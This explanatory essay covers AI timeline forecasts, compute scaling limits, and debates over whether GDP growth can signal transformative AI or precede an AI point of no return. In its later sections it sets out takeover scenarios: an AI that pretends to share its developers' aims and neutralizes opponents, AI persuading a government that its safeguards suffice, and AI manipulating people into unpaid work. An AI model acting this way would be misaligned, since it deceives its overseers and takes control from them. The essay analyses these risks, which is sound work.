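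Alexander considers Cotra's date about twenty years too late, based on what forecasters now expect. Events so far have tested her inputs but not the date. He concludes that the new paradigm in Yudkowsky's argument hasn't appeared, but still credits Yudkowsky with arguing that AI would arrive before 2050, either because deep learning paid off quickly or because researchers found something better.

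Alexander also credits the blogger nostalgebraist, who had argued that Cotra's whole model came down to an assumption that Moore's Law would continue. He thinks nostalgebraist was right to say that an elaborate model can depend on one or two rough guesses, but that Moore's Law did not turn out to be the weak point.

Long before this, Cotra had moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). She gave it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. AI had improved surprisingly fast, and she had come to think that training on short tasks might be enough. She had also lowered the bar for "transformative", reasoning that a system that automated most AI research could soon produce one that automated the rest of science.

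Other forecasters erred in the opposite direction. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* ran Cotra's model with the median forecasts that "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, made in a 2022 tournament. This moved the model's median date from 2050 to about 2090. The biggest reason was that the superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years, compared with every 2.5 years in the version of Cotra's inputs that Hadshar used.

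They also expected the most expensive run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but a run had already exceeded that before Hadshar published the comparison. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 looks much more accurate. At $2 per H100-hour and 25 to 40% utilization, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost between $0.7 billion and $1.1 billion.

Her record on hardware prices is harder to judge, because it depends heavily on how one prices an hour of chip time. In 2022 she raised her 2025 estimate about tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, because of better chips, higher utilization and the discounts that big companies get. Hadshar found that the true figure had already passed this by 2023. But at the rental prices above, a dollar buys only 4.5 to 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is close to her original assumption.

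### How long compute can keep growing

Training compute is easier to forecast a year or two ahead than most things in AI, because a developer has to secure chips, buildings and electricity before starting a large training run. Forecasting further ahead requires knowing which limit will slow its growth first.

Longer runs have been one source of growth, but they have a natural limit. Suppose a run must finish by date T and uses the chips and methods available when it starts, which improve at a continuous rate r. A run of length L then provides effective compute in proportion to

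L × e^(r(T − L))

This is largest when L = 1/r. If chips become 1.41 times faster each year and methods three times better, r is ln(1.41 × 3), or 1.44, and the best run length is about eight months. A developer planning a longer run would do better to start later. Developers can update some methods during a run, so the limit isn't strict. But if Astra's run took about four months, run length can roughly double once more, which would take less than two years at the past rate. Without longer runs, compute growth would drop from fivefold a year to about 3.3-fold.

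Chip supply leaves more room for growth. Astra's roughly 100,000 chips probably made up between 1 and 2% of the world's AI computing power in 2026. That total has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so if training compute grew fivefold a year and runs stayed the same length, the share needed for a run would double every year. A run would need roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power after three years and all of it after about six.

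Electricity could be a limit sooner. The rough estimate of 10²⁷ FLOP for Claude Mythos assumed a training run drawing 300 megawatts for three months. Three more years of fivefold annual growth would make a run 125 times larger. With the same duration and energy efficiency, that run would draw about 37 gigawatts, almost 20 times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. More efficient chips would help, but power plants and grid connections take years to build, so a company planning such a run for 2029 would already need to be arranging the power.

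Spending would reach its limit at about the same time. At the prices above, 10²⁷ FLOP costs roughly $1.4 billion to $2.2 billion. If the compute used per run grows fivefold a year while FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, spending per run has to grow about 3.6-fold a year. After four years, a single run would cost $230 billion to $370 billion, and 1% of US GDP is now about $300 billion. Spending would therefore reach the 1% cap around 2030, rather than in 2042 as in the original example. Final training runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. If that share held, the company's total spending on R&D compute would pass 1% of GDP around the end of 2028.

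Growth in training compute may already have slowed. If the record keeps rising at the rate it did between Grok 3 and Astra, about 1.65-fold a year, the 2030 date in the table becomes 2033, even if methods still improve threefold a year.

Slower compute growth could also affect the methods, if Whitfill and colleagues are right that time horizons grow in proportion to compute growth. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extends a 170-day doubling time and gets month-long tasks at 80% reliability in about four years, with compute growth likely to start slowing near the end of that period. Under Whitfill's rule, the wait would be eight years if compute growth halved at the start and six if it halved after two years.

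The same rule applies to the highest requirement in the table, for which spending reaches the 1% cap in 2031. If progress in methods slows as much as growth in compute does, the date for that requirement moves from 2034 to about 2038.

In Davidson's model, unlike Whitfill's, AI systems speed up AI research. If Davidson is right, automated research could make up for much of the missing compute, as long as AI systems become good enough at research before the slowdown begins.

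## How GDP came to stand for AI progress and technological risk

Cotra used an economic definition of the AI whose arrival she was forecasting. Open Philanthropy summarizes it as AI that drives gross world product to grow by about 20 to 30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate. Other researchers have used economic growth to define how abruptly AI arrives, or have extrapolated ten thousand years of world output into this century. Economists have also built models in which growth changes the yearly chance of a global catastrophe.

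### Growth as a definition

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines "explosive growth" as more than 30% a year. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) also uses 30%, but compares each year's output with the highest output of any earlier year, so that a recovery alone doesn't qualify. If a war cut world output by a quarter and output recovered a year later, year-on-year growth would be 33% even if AI contributed nothing.

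In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) considers how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. According to the forecasting project AI Impacts, he calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

We can compare these definitions by converting doubling times into yearly growth rates. Output that doubles in n years at a steady rate grows by 2^(1/n) − 1 a year.

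| Time for output to double | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly today's pace) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2.6 years | 30% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

"Slow" is a misleading word for growth of 19% a year, which is nearly twice what the fastest East Asian economies sustained during their booms. The definitions also conflict. Steady growth of 25% a year would meet Cotra's definition but not Davidson's, and it would produce a four-year doubling without ever producing a one-year doubling.

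Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a powerful AI system is easier to build than the system itself. He therefore expects someone to build the worse version first, and it would already bring almost as much economic growth and military strength as the better one.

But gradual technical progress doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff by his definition. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, describes an AI sector that improves steadily but is too small to affect the world economy until shortly before it takes over. A commenter replied that whether this happens depends on how fast AI output grows. Suppose AI can do anything people can, so that total output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year and human output grows by 3%, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces about as much as people do. Total output will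 have grown 2.2-fold over the previous four years, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output grows tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces about 12% as much as people do. Total output will have grown by about a quarter over the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast.

### Extrapolating ten thousand years of output

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population and projected that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They chose the exact date as a joke, but the curve matched the historical data. Population growth peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

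David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, tried something similar with world output. His data starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on the equivalent of $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. (The early figures are rough guesses.) Over that period, growth tended to speed up as the economy got larger. The simplest equation for this is

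dY/dt = a × Y^(1 + B)

where Y is output and a is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential and the growth rate never changes. If B is positive, the growth rate rises with output, and output becomes infinite at some finite date T. Solving the equation gives

Y ∝ (T − t)^(−1/B)

Roodman's curve for world output goes to infinity at T = 2047. Output on the curve is $500 trillion ten years before that date and $30.7 quadrillion one year before, which implies that the exponent 1/B is about 1.8. The growth rate in any year is then about 1.8 divided by the number of years left until 2047, or more than 6% in 2019. Actual output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of only 3.7% a year.

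The acceleration comes from a feedback loop. Roodman imagines an economy with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, producing one unit of output. After a generation of investment, it has two units of each. Doubling the first three inputs doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. In the next generation, each input gains four units, going from 2 to 6, and output reaches 6 × 6 = 36. Output therefore grows fourfold and then ninefold. If technology had stayed at 1, output would have gone from 1 to 2 to 4, which is ordinary exponential growth.

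Roodman also built a version with random shocks, to allow for plagues and wars. He hoped this would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, yet in the fitted model it was still practically certain, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either way.

He takes the 2047 result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could surge or collapse, rather than as a forecast, because output can't become infinite. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up to the model, the explosion turned into a crash. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, keeps the 2047 median and again concludes that the world system may be less stable than growth theory suggests.

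Roodman names AI as the most plausible cause of another economic explosion, but the model includes nothing about AI that could be used to predict when it will arrive. The model also fits the last two centuries badly. Growth was faster in the 19th century than the model would have predicted from earlier history, and it has been slower than predicted since 1990.

A bigger problem is that the feedback loop has weakened. For most of history, more output led to more people, who produced more ideas. Since the late 19th century, however, richer societies have tended to have fewer children, which has weakened the link from output to population. AI could restore the loop, because a company can spend its profits on more AI workers much more easily than a country can turn its income into more adults. But advanced AI would have to exist before the model's pattern of growth could return, so the model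 can't predict when advanced AI will arrive.

### Growth in models of catastrophe

Economists who study existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster, have put the chance of catastrophe directly into growth models. Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask whether faster technological progress raises or lowers it. A critique of their work, *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, gives the key equation as

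δₜ = δ̄ × Cₜ^ε × Hₜ^(−β)

Here δₜ is the hazard rate, roughly the chance of an existential catastrophe in year t. Cₜ is the total production of consumption goods, Hₜ is the total production of safety, and δ̄, ε and β are constants.

In the equation, risk rises smoothly with consumption and falls smoothly with safety. Only the total of each matters, so a billion dollars' worth of haircuts adds as much risk as a billion dollars' worth of synthetic DNA. The critics call this a vast simplification but accept that it might be roughly right.

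Even in this simple model, GDP doesn't determine risk. Suppose ε and β are both 1, and two worlds each produce 100 units. One world spends 1 unit on safety and consumes 99, so C/H is 99. The other spends 10 and consumes 90, so C/H is 9. The two worlds have the same GDP, but the first has eleven times the risk.

Whether risk rises with growth depends on how strongly consumption raises the hazard rate (the exponent ε) and how strongly safety lowers it (the exponent β), and nobody has a good way to measure either exponent. If consumption and safety both grow tenfold, the hazard rate stays the same when ε equals β, but roughly triples when ε is 1 and β is 0.5.

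The model also leaves out motives for taking risks other than consumption. In a forum discussion of an early version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter argued that countries, however rich, may spend on dangerous technology because they fear conquest. If so, a world with an arms race would be in more danger than a world with the same output and safety budget but no arms race.

Aschenbrenner and Trammell's main result is that faster progress may lower total risk even if it raises risk in the short run. One reason is that a civilization spends less time at each dangerous stage. Suppose a stage of technology carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe per year. If the stage lasts 100 years, the total chance of catastrophe is 39%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance falls to 22%.

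Their second reason is that richer people will give up more consumption for safety. Another car means less to someone who already has two, and losing a richer future is a bigger loss. Risk could therefore rise at first and later fall as a society gets richer, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve" after a similar theory about inequality. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has studied the related question of how much existential risk a society should accept in return for faster growth from AI. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Even a rich society may keep accepting the risk if every doubling of income is worth as much as the last, but it has much more to lose than to gain if well-being levels off.

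Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) limit their argument for acceleration to "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up technology in all sectors. An AI boom that helped people design pathogens sooner than it helped them design vaccines wouldn't qualify. In a 2025 version, they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically positive and could easily be high. A forecaster who sees GDP growth speed up therefore can't tell from that alone whether the world has become safer or more dangerous.

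### The case for GDP

GDP has more advantages as a measure of AI's overall effect. It is concrete, so people who may never agree on whether a system has "human-level intelligence" can still agree on whether world output has doubled in four years. National statistics offices publish the figures, so nobody has to rely on AI companies to report their own progress.

GDP also covers every sector, so AI would have to do much more than pass exams to raise the world economy's growth rate tenfold. A model can get top marks on a physics exam and still be useless on a building site or in a nursing home.

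It is also hard to raise GDP that much without real effects. A developer can tune a model to a benchmark, or spend heavily on a training run that produces a disappointing model. Neither would do much for world growth, which requires producing many more goods and services that people want.

Trammell (2026), a sharp critic of GDP, accepts in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that GDP tracks prosperity well in three ways. At any given time, richer countries are usually better places to live than poorer ones. Within a country, people are generally better off in a boom than in a slump, and better off than their ancestors were when GDP was lower.

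He objects that forecasters need a fourth kind of correlation, between GDP and prosperity across different possible paths of future technology. He thinks this correlation is weak. If someone could phone us from 2046 and say which of two possible futures had happened, we should often hope to hear it was the one with slower GDP growth.

### Old prices and new prices

Real GDP adds up the quantities of different goods, weighted by price. The choice of prices matters a lot when technology makes one good much cheaper. In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (Wentworth, 2021), an economy produces three units each of apples and brass, both at $1 a unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents a unit, and brass production rises to 15 units. The price and output of apples stay the same.

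Output triples from $6 to $18 at the old prices and rises by 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50, at the new prices, and both calculations are correct.

Wentworth argues that long-run GDP figures mostly use recent prices and therefore mainly measure the goods that technology has changed least. He guesses that the price of a transistor has fallen a trillionfold since 1960. At 1960 prices, the transistors in one modern chip would be worth billions of dollars, but US real GDP has risen only about sixfold since 1960. Even a huge jump in AI could leave the GDP curve looking smooth, because whatever AI had not made cheaper would dominate the total.

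The argument needs some adjustment for countries that use chain-weighting, which updates prices every year and links the yearly growth rates. The US switched to this method in 1996, partly because computer prices were falling so fast. The US formula takes the geometric mean of growth at old and new prices, so the apple-and-brass economy would grow by about 102%. Wentworth thinks his conclusion still holds over long periods under chain-weighting, because a good loses weight once its price has dropped far enough.

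Commenters on Wentworth's post objected that a lower weight is often right. In 1960, a transistor might have helped plan a moon mission, whereas an extra one today might help someone watch a video in higher resolution. One of them pointed out that prices show what a little more of each good is worth to buyers, so real GDP can measure small improvements in well-being correctly, but it can't add up large ones without further assumptions about what people want. Wentworth replied that well-being may be the wrong thing to measure when forecasting AI.

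Measuring GDP at old prices wouldn't solve the problem. Trammell imagines someone turning the oceans into orange juice. At last year's prices, GDP would have grown enormously, even though the main change would be that people at the beach could drink orange juice for free.

### A hundredfold increase in one good

Trammell writes the growth of real consumption as an average weighted by spending:

g = Σ σᵢ × gᵢ

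where gᵢ is the growth in the quantity of good i and σᵢ is its share of spending. A good that takes a tenth of all spending adds 0.5% to the total when its quantity rises by 5%. If its share falls as it becomes abundant, its contribution falls as well.

Suppose an economy produces only software and childcare, and people spend 20% of their money on software. Over ten years, AI increases software output 100-fold, or by 58% a year, while the amount of childcare stays the same. For simplicity, assume that everyone has the same tastes and spends the same share of income on each good at any given prices.

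The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch between the two goods as their relative price changes. At an elasticity of 0.5, total real output relative to the start is

Y = 1 / (0.2/S + 0.8/K)

where S and K are the quantities of software and childcare relative to the start. With S at 100 and K at 1, Y is 1 / 0.802, or about 1.25. Real output has risen by 25% in ten years. Other elasticities change the formula and give very different results:

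| Elasticity of substitution | Software's share of spending after ten years | Total real output | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 1.25× | 2.2% |
| 1 | 20% | 2.5× | 9.6% |
| 2 | 71% | 7.8× | 23% |

In the first row, software becomes so cheap that people spend almost nothing on it. Growth is about 8% in the first year, when software is still a substantial share of spending, and falls below 0.2% by the tenth, even though software output keeps growing at the same rate. Even an infinite amount of software would raise total output by no more than 25%. If childcare also grew by 2% a year, average growth would be 4.3%, well below the rates used to define transformative AI. Measured at the original prices, the economy would have grown almost 21-fold.

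Economists call this drag from slow-growing sectors the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. Jones and Tonetti think the real economy is closer to the first row. In their model, calibrated to historical data, automation speeds up growth, but very slowly, because the elasticity between tasks is well below one. The tasks that people still do are "weak links" that hold back total output even after machines have taken over most of the others.

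### New goods and free goods

The Baumol effect depends on some task that machines can't do much faster than people, so this version of the argument would fail if AI and robots could do everything, including childcare. Trammell's main point is that measured growth could be slow even then, because full automation would also bring new goods.

In his example, an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose quantity eventually grows by 1% a year. People get less and less out of extra food, so they spend a growing share of their money on music. Real GDP growth is 3% when spending is evenly divided between food and music, and it falls to 1% in the long run. Everyone has as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music as well, but GDP grows more slowly.

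Real GDP can also depend on the path an economy took. If the quartets later disappeared, people would have exactly the food they would have had anyway, but measured GDP would be lower than if nobody had ever invented string quartets. Trammell shows that this can't happen if everyone has the same tastes and divides a larger budget in the same proportions as a smaller one, as the software example assumed. But in reality, a billionaire spends a much smaller share of income on rice than a poor farmer does.

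Advanced AI could produce many such goods at once. In another of Trammell's models, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, as digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* already are. By the time each one does, people have moved their spending to newer goods that are still scarce, so measured growth never speeds up.

Free goods also cause a more familiar problem. If a family replaces its paid tutor with a free chatbot, GDP loses the tutoring and gains almost nothing from the chatbot, even if the child learns more. Trammell considers this fixable in principle. Researchers could ask people how much money they would want to give up a free product, as one project already does. They could also estimate the value of work at home, such as cooking, which GDP counts only when someone pays for it.

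An invention's effect on GDP can depend as much on how it reaches the market as on what it does. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagines a pill that adds 30 healthy years to life. If the pill starts out expensive and slowly becomes affordable, it raises GDP a lot. If it is nearly free from the start, it adds little to GDP directly and could wipe out much of the healthcare industry, so the economy might appear to shrink.

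### Replies from the explosive-growth literature

Most growth models still predict faster growth from advanced AI. In their literature review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) found that growth typically speeds up when AI can replace labor in production, and speeds up further when AI also produces new knowledge.

Erdil and Besiroglu explain why. Investment can produce more machines but not, at least not quickly, more workers. If AI can do the workers' jobs, investment can produce both. Their first model is

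Y = A × K^β

where A is productivity and K is the stock of capital, including AI systems. The economy also invests in research to raise A. The exponent λ says how strongly research spending affects progress, and φ says how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates if

λ/φ + β > 1

Doubling all the machines and AI workers should roughly double output, so β should be close to 1. Using published estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find, Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that a β of 0.68 would be enough. The feedback loop is the same as Roodman's, except that AI workers take the place of population growth.

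Their second model has no technological progress at all. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of an AI system that does one worker's job and s is the share of output that the economy saves. They estimate c at $15,000 from the price of chips and a guess that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A saving rate of 20% would then be enough, which is within the historical range for Western countries.

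This result depends on a generous assumption that an H100 performs about 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its peak is 989 trillion for ordinary calculations. At the lower speed, c would be about $60,000, and the economy would have to save 53% of its output. Newer chips have already made up part of the difference, and the estimate for the brain could be wrong by much more than a factor of four. So the calculation makes explosive growth plausible but doesn't show that it would follow as soon as AI could do people's jobs.

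They respond to the Baumol effect by arguing that a bottleneck may limit how far output can rise without limiting how fast it reaches that limit. At an elasticity of 0.5, if AI makes unlimited amounts of goods that originally had a share x of spending, total output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − x). That is a 25% increase when x is 20%, as in the software example above, and a tenfold increase when x is 90%. If the economy got close to the tenfold limit in less than nine years, growth would average about 30% a year, even though a tenth of the original economy had never improved. The gradual acceleration that Jones and Tonetti predict therefore depends partly on how gradually automation spreads.

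Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive economic growth this century at about even. They think most of the counterarguments are too vague about how much growth a bottleneck would allow. They take regulation more seriously as an obstacle, although governments worldwide might have to coordinate for a long time to hold growth back.

Trammell also finds the basic argument for explosive growth powerful. If robots could build more robots, the economy could grow as fast as the robots could copy themselves. Self-copying can be very fast in nature, where some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. But he gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as beaches, historical artifacts or "the human touch", permanently holds growth to no more than about ten times its current rate. He puts the chance that growth never exceeds that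 level at about one half when he includes cases in which new goods or other frictions keep it down.

This makes tenfold growth a poor definition of transformative AI. Sustained growth of 30% a year would be strong evidence that AI had transformed the economy, since it is hard to see what else could cause it, but ordinary growth would be much weaker evidence that AI had not. Trammell suggests choosing a different measure for each question, such as energy use to track how fast civilization is using up its resources. All of these arguments depend on people staying in control long enough for statisticians to measure the growth, and Kokotajlo disputes that they will.

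## Whether the danger could come before the growth

Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, according to Lawfare. In a December 2020 essay against using GDP as an indicator of AI progress, he argues that AI could take the world past the point of no return before annual growth in world output reaches 9%, about three times today's rate, and possibly years before.

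Kokotajlo was partly responding to people who argued that a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 implies nearly a 50% chance of world economic growth of 8% a year by 2025, because progress is usually continuous. Growth stayed near 3%, so anyone who accepts that inference should now think transformative AI by 2032 is unlikely. If Kokotajlo is right, the lack of faster growth is only weak evidence about AI and even weaker evidence about its danger.

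### The argument, premise by premise

He assumes that AI would cause the faster growth. Fusion power or space mining could in principle speed up growth too, but he thinks this very unlikely within twenty years. So he expects growth to speed up some time after AI systems gain the skills to raise it. He compares forecasting AI from GDP trends to forecasting fossil fuel use from temperature trends.

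A point of no return caused by AI would also be an effect of AI's capabilities. But it may require different skills from those that raise growth, and it would follow them after a different delay. In symbols, if c is the date when the necessary skills arrive and d is the delay before they take effect, then

growth speeds up at c_G + d_G

the point of no return comes at c_P + d_P

Suppose AI systems able to raise growth arrive in 2030 but take eight years to spread through the economy, while systems able to seize power arrive in 2033 and need one year to do so. Growth then speeds up in 2038, four years after the point of no return in 2034, even though the systems able to raise it arrived first.

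A forecaster who uses growth to predict when the danger will come would have to show that the two sets of skills arrive together and have similar delays, or that the differences cancel out. Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims this, and writes that "variance and uncertainty are on my side".

This is a good argument that the connection is loose, but uncertainty alone can't show whether the danger or the growth comes first. The connection may also be tighter than Kokotajlo suggests, because the same advances in AI drive both. If the date of each had a standard deviation of five years and the two dates were independent, the gap between them would have a standard deviation of about seven years. With a correlation of 0.8, it would be about three years. Kokotajlo accepts that growth could come first, even by years, but thinks the opposite order is more likely.

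The meaning of "point of no return" also matters. Kokotajlo gives three examples in *The date of AI Takeover*. In one, a developer is holding back a superhuman system that nobody knows how to make safe, and rivals will soon release their own. In another, AI persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that governments won't take warnings seriously. In the third, weaker AI systems are already at work throughout the economy and make so much money that nobody can win support for slowing down.

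In that last case, economic success helps cause the danger, so growth could easily speed up first. Kokotajlo also allows that a gradual loss of control may have begun years ago. That makes his claim hard to check even in hindsight, since observers might never agree on when the point of no return came.

### How the danger could come first

New AI capabilities tend to appear first in systems that are expensive to run. To raise growth, AI has to do many jobs more cheaply than people can. A system that costs $1 million a day couldn't do that, but it could still effectively control a political faction, and many governments could afford the $365 million a year to run it. This argument depends on the system being expensive to run. If training costs billions but each copy is cheap to run, the owner can sell the same capability to businesses right away.

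Cheap AI would still take time to change an economy. Firms have to design new products and robots, test them, build factories and compete with established companies that have already paid for theirs. Kokotajlo later added a possibility Yudkowsky had described, that regulation could hold AI back until the AI is powerful enough to get around the rules. Conquest can be quicker than economic change, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

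*My AI Opinions* calls this delay the "diffusion gap" and defines it as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. New technology can even reduce output at first. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kokotajlo's essay, quoted a textbook by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who explain that the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer all required costly restructuring.

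Christiano expects adoption to be much faster. Kokotajlo reports that when they discussed the essay, Christiano still thought growth would speed up before the point of no return. One reason was that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so firms could use a system to raise growth in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. Kokotajlo found this helpful but didn't change his mind.

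Much of their disagreement is about how long adoption takes compared with the time between generations of AI. If adoption takes eight years and a much better system comes out every year, GDP reflects systems that are eight generations old, but if adoption takes six months, GDP is nearly up to date. AI that speeds up AI research would widen the gap. By the time new products had lifted growth above 3%, developers might have built several better systems, at least one of which could quickly cause a point of no return.

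Governments might also keep the best AI off the market. In a cold war between superpowers, most of the leading research could stay in secret projects while the rest of the economy grew as usual. Some dangerous projects might not show up in GDP at all. Kokotajlo agreed with a commenter who suggested that an AI system could manipulate people into working for it without pay, perhaps because payments are traceable.

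Destructive uses of AI don't need mass deployment. Kokotajlo claims that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could accelerate world growth. He doesn't list them, and "dozens" seems high when only nine countries have nuclear weapons. But the contrast is reasonable, because one laboratory could release an engineered virus, whereas raising world growth to 9% would require millions of firms to change how they work.

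An AI system might not need violence to take control. If a safety method has failed and left the system with harmful aims, it may only need to support the people who already insist that the method worked. In 2020, Kokotajlo described those who would disagree with them as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos". This route gets harder as more people take the risk seriously. He adds that a company or government that dismissed the risk could bring about a similar result by using its AI tools to win the argument, without any scheming by the AI.

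One reader of the essay, who works on making language models truthful, told Kokotajlo there was about an 80% chance that language models would not push annual GDP growth above 20% within ten years. The reader also gave about an 80% chance that risks from AI persuasion would materialize in that time. But a risk could count as materialized just by becoming a mainstream topic, which is far short of a point of no return.

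### Two takeoffs that GDP would misjudge

Instead of Christiano's test, a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling, Kokotajlo would look at the state of the world just before the first likely point of no return. In his sense, a takeoff is slower to the extent that:

- smaller failures have given people a chance to learn
- the important AI systems differ from one another
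- many people are alarmed
- several projects are making progress
- the world has already become strange and eventful

He concedes that this definition is imprecise, but thinks it better captures what matters. He also gives two scenarios in which his definition and Christiano's lead to different conclusions.

In one scenario, useful AI systems take several years to spread, while developers build a far more capable system that only pretends to share their aims. This system needs much less time than that to neutralize its opponents, so the point of no return comes before growth speeds up. By then people have had plenty of warning, because weaker AI is already very profitable and there have been smaller accidents. Afterwards, AI research accelerates so much that growth jumps from 3% a year to 300%. Output would have risen by only 13% in the four years before the jump, which makes this a fast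 takeoff by Christiano's definition, though it is a slow one by Kokotajlo's.

In the other scenario, a government partners with a leading technology company and takes over all the country's major computing centers. They scale up existing designs and produce a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is worse than people at handling objects but better at predicting human behavior, and it persuades the government that certain safeguards are enough. The point of no return passes with little warning. World output still doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, because the system is too expensive to replace many workers and the safeguards limit what it can do. At $10,000 an hour, it costs 200 times as much as a person paid $50 an hour. If its running costs fell by two-thirds each year, it would take almost five years to match that wage.

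These scenarios are thought experiments, so they can't show how often GDP would be misleading. Kokotajlo expects the two definitions to be correlated, but not very strongly.

### European conquest as a precedent

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the world's oceans. He thinks the rest of the world had passed its own point of no return by then. Yet in Roodman's data, world output in 1700 still seems to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. People usually date the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1760, and world growth picked up strongly only around 1850.

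A commenter objected that growth was already unusually fast by 1700, citing population figures. Kokotajlo replied with estimates of world output. The table gives average yearly growth in population and world output, with the output rates calculated from his estimates.

| | 1000–1500 | 1500–1700 | 1700–1820 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK population | 0.14% | 0.39% | 0.76% |
| Spanish population | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.28% |
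| World population | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.41% |
| World output | 0.10% | 0.27% | – |

The UK's growth of 0.14% a year before 1500 was already fast compared with the world's earlier population growth. The commenter pointed out that at that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BCE and 1000 CE. Common estimates are closer to 50-fold.

Kokotajlo answered that earlier centuries had also had bursts of fast growth, so an observer could have dismissed the rise before 1700 as recovery or noise. He had picked 1700 because the change first became clear then, and by that time the conquests had already happened. The commenter gave a modern equivalent in which US output doubles in 15 years and then again in seven, and an observer is sure that something has changed only at the end of the second doubling. The commenter wouldn't find that surprising, and doubted that the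 two of them disagreed. Kokotajlo concluded that the precedent supported his case less than he had thought.

His own output figures also count against the claim that growth hadn't begun to accelerate. World output grew more than two and a half times as fast in 1500–1700 as in the five centuries before. But it still took about 260 years to double, and a tenfold acceleration, the usual standard for transformative AI, would have meant growth of about 1% a year. Spain is a better example for Kokotajlo than the UK, because it conquered far more than England in the 16th century, yet its population growth barely changed. But population is only a rough stand-in for output, and the commenter was right that the world average can hide acceleration in a few countries. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries would be a better measure.

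The historical data can't settle this question. Most long-run GDP estimates come from a single source, the Maddison Project, according to Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It*, and the UK and Spanish population figures do too. Historians and forecasters also disagree about the shape of the growth curve. *A note on historical economic growth* finds gradual acceleration a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the past. If that is right, someone with good statistics in 1700 might have noticed the change. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* considers it plausible that the Industrial Revolution was more like a phase transition. If so, earlier growth would have given much less warning.

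### Objections and replies

One objection is that profitable uses of AI should come before catastrophic ones, because there are many more ways to be useful than to cause a catastrophe. Kokotajlo replies that speeding up world growth would require AI to take over an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%. He thinks that by then AI might well be able to do everything needed for at least one kind of catastrophe.

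His reply depends on how many skills a catastrophe requires. Suppose there are ten separate routes to a point of no return, and AI has automated a random 30% of tasks. If each route requires two skills, there is a 61% chance that AI has all the skills for at least one of them. If each requires five, the chance is only 2.4%. Automation isn't random, though. AI systems might learn to write software and persuade people long before they can run a warehouse, which would support Kokotajlo's argument. But they might also lack one essential skill for a long time.

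Another objection is that GDP is concrete and easy to measure, and a rough proxy is better than none. Kokotajlo replies that he would rather have a vague definition of what matters than a precise definition of something else. His reply works for defining takeoff speed, but it doesn't help someone who needs a number to watch. Kokotajlo is optimistic that researchers can find better proxies.

A critic in a related discussion defended a smaller role for economic measures, which is to set an upper limit on the advantage an AI system would need to take over. A system that controlled more than half of world output could presumably take over by force, without clever persuasion or unproven weapons. The point of no return would probably come much earlier, however, and the limit concerns the share of output that AI controls, which GDP growth doesn't measure.

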